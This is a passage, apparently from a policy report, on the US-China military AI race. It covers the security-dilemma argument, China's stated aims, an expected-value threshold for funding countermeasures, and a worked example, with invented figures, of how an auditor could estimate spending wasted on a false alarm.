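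Scharre describes the competition as a security dilemma, in which each side may automate more of its forces to keep pace with the other until people can no longer control a war. Haste can also weaken testing. The programme for the V-22, an American tiltrotor aircraft, was under pressure to meet its schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

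Other analysts emphasise China's military aims. Stokes (2024) testified to the commission that later proposed a Manhattan Project for AI that China plans to attack the weak points that link American forces, such as satellite connections and supply systems. Finding those points during a battle requires processing information faster than people can, so AI is central to the plan. In 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", and PLA units have since asked for software of this kind in procurement notices. This evidence shows that China wants these capabilities, but not how well they work.

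Stokes and Scharre could both be right, because a rival can pose a serious threat without spending at the rate of an arms race. For a government, the more important question is whether complacency would cost more than a false alarm. In the earlier example, a $1 billion countermeasure that would prevent $4 billion of damage was worth buying if the chance that the threat was real exceeded 25%. Suppose that buying it against an imaginary threat also leads the rival to arm, which costs the buyer another $1 billion. If p is the chance that the threat is real, the purchase is worthwhile only when

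4p > 1 + (1 − p), which means p > 40%.

If the possible damage is $40 billion, the threshold falls to about 5%. People who fear complacency usually have in mind losses at least that large, such as defeat in a war over Taiwan. Their argument is sound if the countermeasure would prevent the loss, but the severity of a threat is not evidence that a particular programme would work.

### How an auditor could measure waste

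Money that a government spends in response to a false alarm is not all wasted. The government might have bought the same thing anyway, and the purchase may have other uses, as DARPA's AI spending in the 1980s did. To estimate the waste, an auditor should therefore subtract from the total what the government would have spent anyway and the value of the other uses. The figures below are invented.

| | Amount |
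|---|---|
| Spending on the programme | $10 billion |
| Minus spending planned before the alarm | $4 billion |
| Minus the value of other uses | $2.5 billion |
| **Net loss from the false alarm** | **$3.5 billion** |
| Part of the loss from money committed after analysts had corrected the estimate | $1.5 billion |

Earlier commitments account for $2 billion of the $3.5 billion loss, and they may have been a reasonable precaution if officials had good evidence when they made them. The remaining $1.5 billion is much harder to defend, because by then the government knew the spending was unwarranted.

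The auditor would need a dated threat estimate, with a probability attached, to see what officials believed when they approved the money. The Pentagon's five-year spending plan from before the alarm would give a first estimate of what the Pentagon would have bought anyway. Delivery and maintenance records would show whether units use the equipment, and for what. The auditor should also check whether officials considered a cheaper way to reduce the uncertainty, such as buying satellite pictures or testing the rival's model, before they bought a countermeasure.

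Even good records would leave some costs and benefits uncertain. A data centre built to beat China may later serve hospitals, but its chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear. The engineers who worked on it might have done something more useful elsewhere. Deterrence is even harder to value, because a rival that never attacks may have been afraid of the new weapon or may never have planned to attack.

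No public audit appears to have estimated how much military AI spending has resulted from exaggerated threats. The Pentagon would first have to settle what counts as AI spending, and Scharre said in his 2025 interview that it did not have a good answer to that question.
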